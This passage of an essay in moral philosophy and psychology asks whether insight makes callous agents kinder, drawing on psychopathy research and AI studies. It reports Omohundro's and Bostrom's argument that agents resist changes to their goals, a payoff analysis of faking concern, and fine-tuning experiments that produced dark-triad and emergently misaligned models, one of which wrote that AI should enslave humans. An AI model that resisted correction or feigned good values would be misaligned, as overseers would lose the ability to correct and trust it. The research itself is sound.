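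Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), defines reasons by what we would want if we were fully rational. The philosopher Chris Zarpentine explains that Smith borrows three conditions from Bernard Williams: a fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones and deliberates correctly. Smith adds that deliberating correctly includes checking whether your desires fit together under general principles, and gaining or dropping desires to improve the fit. Moral truths of the kind he has in mind exist only if everyone who met these conditions would end up wanting the same things. Smith admits that we don't know whether they would, but he is optimistic.

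A callous person might seem to be evidence against this optimism. Smith replies that such a person is intellectually arrogant, because he sticks to his opinion about what rational people would want even though nearly everyone disagrees and he can't explain why he should be right. Zarpentine objects that this assumes people will eventually agree, which is the point in dispute. The callous person could also avoid the charge of arrogance if he has no opinion about what rational people would want and simply wants something different.

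### What counts as having a reason?

Williams himself was less hopeful. In "Internal and External Reasons" (1979) he argued that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from their existing motives could lead them to do it. Suppose a man wants a gin and tonic and is about to make one with petrol, which he believes is gin. He has no reason to drink it, since he would not want to if he knew what it was.

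In a later essay, Williams discussed a man who treats his wife badly and doesn't care. We can call him selfish and brutal, and say it would be better if he were nicer to her. But Williams thought the man had no reason to be nicer if sound deliberation could never connect being nicer with anything he cares about.

This view is broader than it sounds, because Williams counted loyalties and emotional habits as motives, and imagination as part of deliberation. The husband might picture his wife's day and find that it bothers him. Reasoning could make anyone care except a person who has no such motive.

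Korsgaard replied in 1986 that Williams had shown less than he thought. She agreed that a reason must be able to move people, but only insofar as they are rational. If the husband stays unmoved, he may have a reason and be failing to respond to it. To rule this out, Williams has to assume, much as Hume did, that deliberation can only work from motives we already have.

### The amoralist

Motivational internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong necessarily has some motivation not to do it. Externalists think the judgment usually comes with the motivation, but that someone could make the judgment without it. If internalism is true, a callous person who became convinced that cruelty was wrong would be at least slightly motivated to avoid it. But if he remained completely unmoved, an internalist would have to conclude that he was not really convinced, so internalism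 doesn't show that argument can convince him.

In the 1980s David Brink defended externalism with the example of an amoralist, who agrees that an act is wrong and asks why he should care. Brink argued that we can make sense of such a person, so moral judgment doesn't necessarily involve motivation.

Internalists often answer that the amoralist uses "wrong" in inverted commas, to mean "what other people call wrong". But Brink's amoralist need not be repeating other people's opinions. He could decide that his whole society is mistaken to accept eating meat, argue against it better than anyone else, and still eat it.

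Smith defends a weaker form of internalism, which holds that someone who judges an act right is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. This allows for a depressed father who thinks he should play with his son but has no desire to. The philosopher Michael Stocker listed tiredness, apathy and despair among the states that can stop us from wanting what we value. An amoralist is therefore a counterexample to Smith's view only if he is also practically rational.

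### Are psychopaths irrational?

Philosophers became interested in psychopaths because they look like real amoralists. Shaun Nichols argued in 2002 that psychopaths threaten moral rationalism, the view that moral requirements are requirements of reason. If rationalism were true, people who don't care about morality should have some defect of reason. But psychopaths seem to reason well and to have an emotional defect instead. Zarpentine makes much the same argument against Smith and concludes that some psychopaths may be fully rational and still never come to want what others want.

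Both arguments rely on Blair's report that psychopaths fail to tell moral rules from conventions, but later research has cast doubt on that finding. Nichols also gave students a description of a psychopath who says he knows that hurting people is wrong but doesn't care, and most of them thought he really understood that it was wrong. This is evidence that ordinary people don't take "understanding" to require caring, but it can't show what actual psychopaths understand.

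Kennett (2006), in *Do psychopaths really threaten moral rationalism?*, replies that rationalism is compatible with the evidence. In an earlier paper, she had argued that autistic people can be conscientious without much empathy, and concluded that psychopaths must lack concern for reasons. That comparison now looks weak because autistic people usually react to others' distress, as Frick and Kemp point out.

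Maibom (2005), in *Moral unreason*, replies more directly that psychopaths' practical reasoning is impaired, so rationalists can explain their immorality as well as anyone. There is some evidence for an impairment. In a card game that Joseph Newman and his colleagues designed in the 1980s, the chance of winning fell steadily as the game went on. Psychopathic prisoners kept playing too long and lost more money than other prisoners. But when they had to wait five seconds after seeing each result, they stopped at about the same point as the others, so they could apparently reason about the odds when made to pause.

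Even if psychopaths reason badly about their own interests, that may not be why they are callous. A patient swindler who plans very well may be just as callous as an impulsive mugger. Correcting the mugger's reasoning might also just make him better at getting what he wants, for example by teaching him to stop while he is ahead.

In *Moral Rationalism and Psychopathy*, Coates (2017) thinks rationalists should instead argue that emotion is part of how people respond to reasons. He draws on the neurologist Antonio Damasio, whose patients with damage to the front of the brain kept their intelligence but made ruinous decisions. Damasio thought they had lost the gut feelings that steer other people away from bad choices. On this view, a person with an emotional defect can also have a defect of reason.

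The view that responding to reasons requires certain feelings may save rationalism, but it removes most of rationalism's usefulness to a reformer. If the view is right, someone without those feelings would need to acquire them before even better arguments, heard over years, could make him care.

*On Rational Amoralists* argues that calling psychopaths irrational is either empirically false or conceptually problematic. If "irrational" means bad at pursuing one's own ends, the claim doesn't fit the evidence. If it means something more, philosophers have to explain what, and defining indifference to others as irrational would assume what they set out to prove.

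### Why experiments can't settle it

Psychopaths' answers to moral questions are mostly close to other people's, with some differences over accidents, fear and norms (see the earlier section on moral judgment). Philosophers on both sides can accept these findings.

If psychopaths answer moral questions correctly, externalists will say they judge sincerely but don't care. Internalists can say psychopaths are just reciting. Sinnott-Armstrong's *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* raises the possibility that their moral talk is only a verbal performance. If psychopaths answer incorrectly, internalists can say they lack moral concepts, and externalists can look for other examples of amoralists.

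Victor Kumar tried to avoid this stalemate in 2016 by treating moral judgment as a natural kind, a category whose typical features we can discover by studying ordinary cases. People normally treat moral wrongs as serious, and as wrong whatever the authorities say. Kumar thought psychopaths only partly share this pattern, and so make "proto" moral judgments. If so, they are not clear counterexamples to internalism. But Kumar also criticized internalism for not explaining why their judgments are impaired. His proposal is sensible, though it depends on the same disputed experiments.

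Disputes about psychopaths also often depend on an ambiguity in what it means to be insensitive to moral reasons. Finlay (2011), in *The Selves and the Shoemaker*, notes that it can mean failing to recognise those reasons or failing to be moved by them. Evidence that psychopaths aren't moved by moral reasons is therefore not evidence that they fail to recognise them.

Internalism is also extremely hard to refute by experiment because it requires only *some* motivation. A mugger who feels faintly reluctant but robs his victim anyway is not a counterexample. Researchers would have to show that he felt no reluctance at all, which no brain scan or questionnaire can do.

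### What could full information achieve?

Real people never have all the facts or think them through completely, so philosophers have asked what would happen if they did. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed a procedure called "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly calls to mind all the relevant facts about a desire, as vividly as possible and at the right moments, without reward, praise or pressure from anyone. Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive this procedure.

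Suppose a woman won't hire people from a certain town because one of them once stole from her. She thinks repeatedly and vividly about how unusual the thief was, and her aversion fades. Brandt thought this would work through ordinary learning, much as a fear of dogs fades after someone meets enough harmless ones.

It is less clear how the procedure would create concern for others in someone who had none. If vivid thoughts change desires by linking them with feelings, a person who feels little in response to others' pain has few relevant feelings to link. A sadist might enjoy the procedure, and if his cruelty survived it, that cruelty would be rational by Brandt's definition.

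Allan Gibbard gave this problem its best-known form while discussing Korsgaard's work. He imagined an ideally coherent version of Caligula, a Roman emperor notorious for cruelty. This Caligula's only aim is to make others suffer. He has his facts right and his desires don't conflict, and he still wants to torture people however long he reflects.

*Objectivity and Truth* (2010) describes how three schools of philosophy respond. The last column of the table below shows what their answers imply about insight.

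| School | Could this Caligula exist? | Has he a reason to torture? | Would perfect reflection stop him? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantians | No | No | Yes |
| Humeans | Yes | Possibly | No |
| Moral realists | Yes | Torture is wrong whatever he values | Not necessarily |

Sharon Street, a Humean, holds that what a person has reason to do depends on what follows from that person's own values. She therefore accepts that someone who cared only about torturing others would have a reason to torture. In a 2009 paper, she argued that such a character would have to be so unlike any human being that our reactions to real torturers are a poor guide to him. We would also have every reason to stop him. Actual cruel people usually care about something else, such as a brother or their good name, and reflection might influence them through those concerns.

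Many people find Street's conclusion repugnant, and the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin took this as a strong reason to prefer realism, which holds that torture is wrong no matter what anyone wants. But repugnance may not be a reliable guide to whether morality is objective. Hopster (2017), in *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*, describes experiments in which people's belief in objective moral answers varied with the topic. In one, people treated robbing a bank to pay for a holiday as an objective matter in 60 to 85% of cases, but early abortion in only 15%. Hopster thinks anti-realists can explain this pattern at least as well as realists can.

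### Parfit's reply

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit, an influential recent defender of moral realism, imagined a man who cares about his future in the normal way, except that he doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs about Tuesdays, but his preference still seems irrational.

If callousness is a failure of reason, then some basic desires are mistaken even when they are fully informed and consistent, and Hume was wrong. Farnam Street's *Does Anything Matter?* reports that Parfit thought we can simply see that we have a reason to avoid future agony, just as we can see that 1 + 1 = 2. He thought we also have reasons to prevent the agony of others, so on his view a callous agent like Caligula is overlooking real reasons.

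Street replied that the Tuesday case is less clear than it looks. Perhaps the man's preferences change at midnight, so that every Tuesday he bitterly regrets what he arranged on Monday. Then he is more like several people in conflict than one person making a mistake. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) answers that such changes of preference complicate the example, and argues for a different reading.

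The step from one's own agony to other people's is also harder than Parfit's comparison with arithmetic suggests. Nearly everyone wants to avoid agony, so agreement that we have a reason to avoid it doesn't tell us whether the reason comes from the agony itself or from our desire to avoid it. If it comes from the desire, Caligula may have no reason to end his victims' agony, because they want it to stop and he doesn't.

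Even if Parfit is right, Caligula could go on torturing people, because Parfit distinguished having a reason from being moved by it. A realist who expects insight to improve Caligula must also claim that seeing the truth would move him.

### The escalator of reason

Peter Singer gives a more hopeful account of history in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). He compares starting to reason to stepping onto an escalator whose top we can't see. Early humans who wanted to defend their conduct to their group had to give reasons that others could accept, so "because it benefits me" was not enough. Once people reason like this, they can notice that their tribe is one among many and that, from a neutral point of view, its members' interests are no more important than anyone else's. Concern, in Singer's account, thus spreads from family to tribe, to nation, to all humans and eventually to animals.

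People have come to condemn slavery and to recognise the rights of women and workers. Smith credits these changes to reason. The philosopher Richard Rorty, whom Zarpentine quotes, thought it more likely that people had become easier to move with "sad and sentimental stories". The two explanations are hard to separate historically because campaigners against slavery used arguments and heart-rending stories together.

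Singer's escalator argument also doesn't show that reasoning leads everyone to impartial concern. In his account, the first people to reason this way had to justify themselves to people they lived among and depended on. A tyrant who answers to nobody doesn't have to justify himself, and a clever hypocrite can give his group impartial reasons and ignore them in private. In *Practical Ethics* (1979), Singer discussed psychopaths and concluded that no answer to the question "Why act morally?" would give everyone an overwhelming reason to do so.

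### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) extended the dispute to nonhuman minds. He claims that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal", meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. His examples include an artificial intelligence that wants only to count the grains of sand on a Philippine island, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

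"More or less" allows for a few exceptions. A very simple mind might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014) observes that intelligence in this sense guarantees neither wisdom nor benevolence, although we like to think they come with it.

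The thesis is about what is possible, and doesn't imply that every combination is equally likely or easy to build. How often very intelligent minds turn out callous depends on how they get their goals, for instance by evolution or design. Someone who accepts the thesis could expect most intelligent beings to be kind, or hardly any.

The most serious objection is that moral truths might move any mind able to grasp them:

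1. There are moral truths.
2. A sufficiently intelligent mind would come to understand them.
3. Anyone who fully understood them would be moved to act on them.
4. So a sufficiently intelligent mind would be moved to act morally.

Hume would reject the third premise, but Bostrom doesn't want to rely on Hume. Bostrom argues that a mind could be superb at planning and still lack some faculty needed to understand moral truths fully, which would make the second premise false. Or it might understand them but have other desires that outweigh any moral motivation. This second reply is effective against internalism, which claims only that moral understanding brings some motivation, because a machine might feel slightly reluctant to turn people into paperclips and still do it.

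The first reply is less satisfying, because moral philosophers use the same abilities as other thinkers, such as spotting inconsistencies and imagining unfamiliar cases. It would be odd for a mind to surpass us at all of these and fail only at ethics. A defender of Bostrom could say the machine might know every argument in moral philosophy and predict what each philosopher would conclude, without being moved by any of it. But whether that would count as full understanding is the same question philosophers disagree about in the case of psychopaths.

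Another objection is that Bostrom makes his thesis too easy to defend by defining intelligence as skill at achieving goals. If intelligence also includes seeing which goals are worth pursuing, the thesis may be false. Bostrom chose the narrow definition because he wanted to predict what powerful agents would do, and an agent can be dangerous without being wise. So defined, the thesis gives no reason to expect that greater planning ability would improve a callous agent's values, but it leaves open whether moral understanding would.

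### Which premises each side needs

To show that insight must improve every callous agent, a Kantian needs the premise that anyone who acts for reasons is already committed to caring about others. A realist needs there to be moral truths that a callous agent could come to understand and would then be moved by. Both also need the resulting motive to be strong enough to outweigh the agent's other desires. Nobody has established any of these premises, and the one about the motive's strength gets the least attention.

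The pessimist needs only the claim that one agent like Caligula could exist, which is weaker than Hume's claim that reason never creates a basic desire. Such an agent is hard to rule out, but imagining him doesn't prove that he is possible, since people can also imagine proving a theorem that turns out to be false.

A psychologist who hopes to improve actual callous people needs most of them to have some concern, however weak or narrow, that reasoning could build on, but she doesn't need the Kantian or realist premises. Whether most callous people have such a concern is an empirical question that philosophical argument can't settle.

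## Would a callous agent choose to change?

A callous person who understood himself better might decide to become more caring and seek treatment, so insight could improve his values indirectly. But Larsen notes that Cleckley's psychopathic patients were not troubled by their own attitudes. The encyclopedia entry *Psychopathic Personality* describes a "strange lack of insight" in people who keep talking confidently after telling lies they know others have detected.

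A callous person may not realize that he is callous, or he may realize it and not mind. Better self-understanding would help only in the first case.

### Do callous people know what they are like?

In 2011 Miller, Jones and Lynam asked 64 people in the community to describe their own psychopathic traits, and compared the answers with those of people who knew them. The two sets of ratings agreed well (median r = .64), and there was only modest evidence that people described themselves as less psychopathic than others did. The researchers suggest that clinicians may have mistaken a lack of concern for a lack of insight. But the study was small, and its participants had nothing to lose by being honest, unlike a prisoner who wants parole.

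Callous people also seem to know that their traits cause problems. *Insight Regarding the Presence of Antagonism-Related Traits and Their Subsequent Impairment* (2019) found this in two samples, although the awareness was weaker in the second.

Much of this research measures "antagonism", which here means manipulativeness, deceitfulness and grandiosity. All three are among the Factor 1 traits on Hare's checklist, but someone can have them without being especially callous. Sleep, Lynam and Miller surveyed 497 American adults and found that more antagonistic people reported both more problems from these traits (r = .80) and more benefits (r = .51). In *New psychology research suggests people have more insight into their personality impairments*, Dolan (2021) quotes a participant who said this side of their personality had damaged relationships but was "integral to getting ahead" at work. This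 participant had plenty of insight, but recognizing the benefit at work was a reason not to change.

### Do they want to change?

Few of the people in that survey wanted to be less antagonistic. *Is Personality Pathology Ego-Syntonic?* (Sharpe, 2022) reports that only 9% wanted to change their antagonism by 10 points or more on a 100-point scale, while 47% wanted to change how prone they were to negative emotions by that much. About a quarter of the 9%, or about ten people, wanted to become more antagonistic. But we can't infer much about callous people from these figures. Someone who scores 5 out of 100 for antagonism can't lower it by 10 points, and across the traits in the survey, people who wanted to change tended to have higher scores than those who didn't.

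In Sharpe's own study, 401 American adults rated how much they liked such traits. The more antagonistic people were, the more they tended to like antagonism in themselves (r = .49). But even people who scored at least one standard deviation above average in antagonism rated it below the midpoint of the scale, so they still disliked it, but less than others did. People who named manipulativeness or grandiosity as their dominant trait tended to like it, although at most 19 people named each trait.

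Mild dislike may not be enough to make anyone seek treatment. In *Which positive personality traits do people want to change?*, Gander and Wagner (2023) report from earlier research that people who are less outgoing or less conscientious usually want to be more so. But people with high psychopathy or narcissism scores were no keener than others to lower them, and people with high Machiavellianism scores tended to want to become even more Machiavellian.

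Callous people are not alone in giving moral improvement a low priority. Sun and Goodwin's *Do People Want to Be More Moral?* (2020) covered 800 people and 958 others who knew them well. Both groups were less interested in changing the first group's honesty, compassion or fairness than in changing traits such as anxiety and sociability. London Business School's *What's in it for me?* gives two reasons: people think they are already highly moral, and they expect other kinds of self-improvement to make them happier. In two studies of more than 9,500 adults, Gander and Wagner also found that participants were keener to develop strengths that go with well-being, and that the moral value of a strength made no difference.

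However, many people say they would like to care more. *How and Why People Want to Be More Moral* asked 1,818 people to name a change that would make them more moral, and the most common answers were about compassion. *Moral Migration* reports that most participants in another study wanted more concern for others, and that those who wanted it tended to gain it faster over 15 weeks. These were mostly ordinary people describing themselves, and someone who says he wants to be more compassionate presumably has some compassion already.

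### Practising kindness

Callous people might be willing to practise kindness even if they don't want to give up their dark traits. Nathan Hudson, a psychologist at Southern Methodist University, studied 467 students with an average age of 20 for about four months. The students said how they wanted to change, received weekly tasks meant to help, and regularly answered questions about their personalities. Tasks for becoming more agreeable, meaning kinder and more considerate, included giving charity the money they would normally have spent on themselves and asking a stranger about their life.

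The journal digest *Pandora's Box* (2022) reports that participants generally did not want to change their dark traits, but those who did tended to succeed. The agreeableness tasks also reduced narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. According to SMU's *A surprising way to tamp down ugly Dark Triad personality traits*, they worked even for students who had said they wanted more of these traits. None of the tasks for other personality traits reduced all three.

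Students with high dark-trait scores also said they wanted to become more agreeable. Hudson guesses that manipulative people want to be kind but find manipulation useful. The students may also have wanted to be liked, which is useful to a manipulator, or thought that "agreeable" sounded good.

The trial is weak evidence that callous people can become caring. Nobody assessed the students clinically, and their dark-trait scores came from a 27-item questionnaire. The students were given tasks based on what they wanted to change, so those who practised agreeableness were probably more willing than the others to become agreeable. The students also rated themselves, and one who has spent months doing small favours may start to describe himself as kind because of the favours, whether or not he cares more about the people he helped. The evidence would be more convincing if friends noticed the change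 without knowing which tasks he had done.

### Judging new values by old ones

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that a callous agent would choose to change. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that agents with clear goals will usually try to keep them. He imagined an agent that loves books and an arsonist who wants to make it enjoy burning them. The agent can foresee that it would destroy books after the change. It judges that future by its current values, so it will try hard to stop the arsonist.

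Bostrom makes a similar argument in *The Superintelligent Will*. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to resist changes to them. This reasoning applies equally to cruel and kind goals.

In the simple model from the first section, w is the weight an agent gives to others. Suppose a callous builder cares only about himself (w = 0), and a new treatment would raise his w to 0.5. He would then repair faults that he could have hidden, which would leave him 30 units worse off and his customers 200 units better off.

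| Choice | Effect on him | Effect on customers | Score by his present values (w = 0) | Score by his new values (w = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse, with no penalty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accept | −30 | +200 | −30 | 70 |
| Refuse, and lose business | −40 | 0 | −40 | −40 |

If there is no penalty for refusing, he refuses, because −30 is worse than 0. More information would not change his mind. Even if he knows exactly how much his customers would gain, and that he would later be glad he had been treated, he has to decide with the values he has now.

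Suppose architects then stop working with builders who have not had the treatment, which would cost him 40. He now accepts, because losing 30 is better than losing 40. His reason is entirely selfish, but if the treatment works, he will care about his customers and won't want to reverse it, even if the architects change their policy. Going back would gain him 30 but cost his customers 200. Under his new values, he would count their loss as 100, for a total of 30 − 100 = −70.

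The model doesn't imply that someone who already cares a little would choose to care more. A builder with a weight of 0.2 already makes every repair that is worth more than five times as much to his customers as it costs him. A weight of 0.5 would lead him to also make repairs worth only two to five times their cost, which are too expensive by his present values.

Real people often want to care more than they do. They may value being compassionate for its own sake, which Bostrom lists as an exception to his argument, or they may want help to act on the concern they already have. For example, a father who loves his children but keeps forgetting to call them might set a reminder to help him act on his values without changing them.

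People can also change without deciding to. The argument assumes that an agent has clear goals and can foresee what will change them, but few people can predict how a new job or friendship will affect what they care about. If Hudson's result is right, students who wanted to be more manipulative became less so by doing tasks they had agreed to for other reasons.

### Why not just pretend?

The selfish builder could also imitate concern. He could repair faults only when someone is likely to check, and learn to sound sorry about the rest. Suppose this lowers his score by 10, and getting caught lowers it by another 40. If the probability of getting caught is q, his expected score is −10 − 40q. Real change scores −30, so pretending is better for him whenever q is below 0.5.

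Real change becomes a better choice than pretence if exposure is likely or the penalty for deception is heavy. If the penalty were 100 instead of 40, the agent would prefer real change once the risk of exposure exceeded 20%. Long relationships also make pretence riskier. If he has a 5% chance of exposure each year, the total risk passes 50% in the fourteenth year.

The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that moral feelings can benefit the people who have them, because someone who would feel guilty about cheating tends to show it in ways that are hard to fake, and so attracts partners who would avoid a known cheat. But this works only if other people can tell the difference. The psychopaths at Oak Ridge were as likely as other patients to reach positions of trust, although they behaved worse, so some callous people may find it easy to pretend.

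The builder's choice also depends on whether a treatment works. No treatment reliably makes callous adults care about others, so for now a man who faces a penalty for being callous can often change little except his conduct. That may protect his customers while someone is checking, but he will have no reason to continue when the checks stop.

Incentives don't always favour kinder values either. Omohundro notes that an agent might benefit from making itself vengeful, because its enemies would then take its threats more seriously. Similarly, a gang leader whose rivals respect only ruthlessness has a selfish reason to care less about others.

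### Is it dangerous to enhance intelligence first?

If callous people won't usually choose better values, making everyone more intelligent could be risky. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued this in 2008 and again in *Unfit for the Future* (2012). They think it is generally easier to harm people than to help them. Most drivers could kill several people in a minute by driving into a crowd, but few ever get the chance to save as many lives. Science makes this worse by giving small groups the power to kill millions. Cognitive enhancement, meaning drugs or other technology that improves thinking, would speed up science and let more people use the results.

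The argument holds even if very few people are malicious. Suppose one person in 10 million wants to cause mass death, which is 800 people in a world of 8 billion. If one person in a thousand is able to make a deadly virus, and ability is unrelated to malice, the expected number of people who are both malicious and able is 0.8. If enhancement lets one person in a hundred make the virus, the expected number rises to 8. To bring it back to 0.8, 90% of the malicious people would have to lose their wish to kill.

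These numbers are invented, but it is reasonable to assume that ability and malice are unrelated, since intelligence and psychopathy are almost uncorrelated. Persson and Savulescu concluded that we also need research into moral enhancement, which for them mainly means strengthening altruism and the sense of justice. They thought it should probably be compulsory if it became safe and effective, because the people who need it most are the least likely to want it.

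The bioethicist John Harris replied in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011) that better reasoning is the main route to better conduct. Many people do harm because they have false beliefs, for instance about other races, and education can correct these. Harris also argued that strong feelings can make us act badly. For example, a doctor who can't bear to cause pain may fail to vaccinate a child. Harris added that we need clever people to stop the disasters that Persson and Savulescu fear, including natural ones such as new diseases.

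Harris also worried about freedom. He thought acting well deserves credit only if we could have acted badly, so a treatment that made wrongdoing impossible would destroy virtue. Persson and Savulescu answered that moral enhancement need not make wrongdoing impossible. People who are naturally kind are still free to be cruel, and a treatment that made others equally kind would leave them just as free.

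Harris's case for reasoning is strongest for people who care about others but misjudge the facts. Someone who opposes vaccines because he thinks they hurt children may change his mind when he learns that they save lives. The case is weakest for callous people, because mistaken beliefs about others are not their main problem. Persson and Savulescu stress that a good person must be motivated to do what is right as well as know what it is. The evidence on moral education partly supports them, since programmes that improved young offenders' moral judgment hardly affected reoffending.

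But this doesn't show that we should delay cognitive enhancement until moral enhancement is ready. The estimate of 8 potential killers leaves out the people whom enhancement would make better at catching them or designing vaccines. Cognitive enhancement is a net danger only if it helps attackers more than defenders, and that probably depends on the technology. Moral enhancement is also a long way off, since the brain-stimulation experiments described earlier had unreliable effects even in healthy adults.

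### Changing psychopaths without their consent

The case for compulsory moral enhancement may look strongest for psychopaths, since they do a lot of harm and rarely ask for help. Maibom, who argued that psychopaths' practical reasoning is impaired, discussed the ethics of treating them in *To Treat a Psychopath* (2014). Doctors normally treat adults for their own benefit and with their consent. A contented psychopath may not suffer from being callous, so making him care might mainly benefit other people. But he might have selfish reasons to want better self-control if his impulsiveness keeps landing him in prison.

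In *The Moral Bioenhancement of Psychopaths* (2017), Elvio Baccarini and Luca Malatesti defend compulsory treatment by appealing to reasons that psychopaths themselves have. Psychopaths don't want other people to cheat or attack them, so they have reason to want the other psychopaths they deal with to be treated. Baccarini and Malatesti argue that a psychopath can't fairly demand treatment for others while exempting himself, so we can justify compulsory treatment to each psychopath.

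One objection is that a selfish person would like everyone else to be honest so that he can exploit them. The builder would be delighted if his suppliers took the treatment and he didn't have to. Baccarini and Malatesti can reply that a fair rule can't make an exception just for him. That may justify forcing the treatment on him, but it won't make him want it, because he doesn't care about being fair.

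Consent is still a problem when the agent is offered a choice. A prisoner who can leave five years early if he accepts treatment is in the same position as the builder who would lose 40 by refusing. Some people would call this coercion. Others would say the prisoner is better off with the offer than without it, provided the original sentence was fair and he understands the risks. He should also know that the treatment is meant to change what he cares about, since he might accept help with his temper but object to having his values changed.

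If the builder were compelled to have the treatment, his gratitude afterwards would be weak evidence that changing him was right. He would be grateful because the treatment scores 70 by his new values, and an agent whose values have been successfully changed tends to approve of the change. Omohundro's book lover would also be pleased with the arsonist's work once it had been changed to enjoy burning books.

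## Do more capable AI systems have better values?

Nobody can yet give a callous adult new values, but AI developers routinely change how their systems treat people. Most of the relevant experiments use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers first adjust billions of a model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that it predicts the next word in a huge amount of text, mostly written by people. They then train the model further to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests.

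A model's dispositions come from this training, and more training can alter them directly, whether or not the model would have agreed. Researchers can copy a model, train one copy to be cruel and another to be kind, and give both the same tests, which nobody could do with people.

A callous model is one that gives little weight to other people's interests when it chooses. Blair traces human callousness to a weak reaction to other people's distress, but a model with no feelings might still reliably choose what is best for others. Even so, models may resemble people in some ways because they learn from human writing. Anthropic, which makes Claude, argues that human-like behaviour seems to be a model's default rather than something developers must work to instil.

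### Training models on dark answers

In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) used personality questionnaires to try to create callous models. To get a human pattern to compare the models with, they first gave 318 adults online tests covering dark triad traits, empathy, risk-taking, moral dilemmas and lying for money. As in earlier research, people with high psychopathy scores tended to report little affective empathy.

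The researchers then fine-tuned seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, training them further on a small, chosen set of examples. Each example paired a questionnaire item, such as a statement that it is wise to flatter important people, with the most Machiavellian, narcissistic or psychopathic answer. They used 36 items for Machiavellianism, 40 for narcissism, up to 64 for psychopathy, and all of these together for a combined "dark" variant. They also made "light" variants by reversing the answers. This produced eight variants of each model, or 56 in total.

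They tested the models on a different dark triad questionnaire, which shared no items with the training data, and on 20 moral dilemmas. In half the dilemmas, the harmful act would do more good than harm, as when killing one person saves several. In the other half it would not, so neither someone who judges acts by their consequences nor someone who follows moral rules should approve of it. Killing the foreign student in the earlier hospital example to spare other people stomach cramps would be a harm of this second kind.

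| Variant | Endorsed harm that no moral theory supports | Endorsed harm for a greater good | Told lies that paid | Machiavellianism score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 22.3% | 49.6% | 34% | 2.73 |
| Combined dark | 44.3% | 71.9% | 48% | 3.99 |
| Machiavellian | 54.0% | 71.2% | 48% | 4.22 |
| Psychopathic | 50.2% | 70.6% | 51% | 3.96 |
| Narcissistic | 40.3% | 67.5% | 54% | 3.81 |

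These are large changes for so little training, and none of the training examples told the models to lie or to approve of harm in a dilemma. But a model that answered yes or no at random would endorse half of the harmful acts and lie half the time, and some of the figures are close to that. Lulla and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning made the models less usable in general and worse at following instructions, so a damaged model might have drifted from 22% towards 50% without becoming more callous.

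Damage can't explain everything, because endorsement of harm for a greater good started near 50% and rose to about 70%. The dilemmas come from work by Conway and Gawronski, whose method separates two influences on a person's answers. One is sensitivity to consequences, which is the gap between the two kinds of dilemma:

- original models: 0.496 − 0.223 ≈ 0.27
- combined dark variant: 0.719 − 0.443 ≈ 0.28

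The other is aversion to doing harm. It is the share of greater-good dilemmas in which the model refused to act, divided by one minus the first figure:

- original models: 0.504 / 0.727 ≈ 0.69
- combined dark variant: 0.281 / 0.724 ≈ 0.39

By this rough calculation from the averages, the dark variant was as sensitive to consequences as before but much less averse to doing harm. Luke and colleagues found a similar pattern in psychopathic people. However, Conway and Gawronski's method doesn't separate an aversion to harm from a general preference for doing nothing, so the training may only have made the models more willing to act.

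The claim that the models mirrored particular human traits is weaker. All four dark variants scored highest on Machiavellianism, whichever trait the researchers had aimed for. The Machiavellian variants scored higher on psychopathy (3.86) than the psychopathic ones (3.58). The training seems to have produced a generally nasty character more than three distinct ones.

Lulla and colleagues also point out that narcissistic variants, like narcissistic people, described themselves as better at understanding others' feelings. But when the researchers used their human data to predict narcissism in held-out participants, the predictions were less accurate than guessing the average for everyone (R² = −.09). The variants' match with the human pattern is weak evidence because that pattern is so unreliable.

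Can a model be both capable and callous? On the empathy questionnaire, the dark variants reported much less affective empathy, while their cognitive empathy scores stayed the same or rose. That looks like the human combination of understanding others and not caring about them. But the models were describing themselves, and nobody tested whether they could work out what someone was feeling. The experiment also didn't test general ability. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, came out in 2024 and 2025 and were already old when the results appeared.

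### Emergent misalignment

More striking evidence comes from training unrelated to personality. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users code with security flaws without warning them. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a set of questions the researchers had selected, which were unrelated to code. It sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for cases like this, where training a model in a narrow bad habit leads to many kinds of bad behaviour.

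The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for flawed code for a class on computer security. The code was equally insecure, so it can't have caused the effect alone. More likely, the model picked up what the examples implied about the character of whoever wrote the code. Someone who secretly gives a customer dangerous code is probably untrustworthy in other ways, but supplying it for a lesson doesn't suggest that.

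Researchers at OpenAI found support for this explanation in patterns of internal activity, which they call "misaligned persona" features, that grew stronger in models with emergent misalignment. Strengthening one of these patterns made the model behave worse, and suppressing it made the model behave better. The phrase "bad boy persona" also appeared in some models' written reasoning. A small amount of further fine-tuning could reverse the misalignment, even with examples unrelated to the ones that had caused it.

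This is very different from psychopathy, which nobody can induce with a few thousand examples or reverse with a few more. The models presumably knew as much about ethics after the training as before, but they used that knowledge differently.

Greater capability doesn't seem to protect models against emergent misalignment. Owain Evans, one of Betley's co-authors, discussed the research on the 80,000 Hours Podcast in mid-2026. According to Qureshi's (2026) summary, stronger models are more vulnerable than weaker ones. Perhaps they are better at inferring a character from a few clues. If so, a more capable model would also learn a good character more readily.

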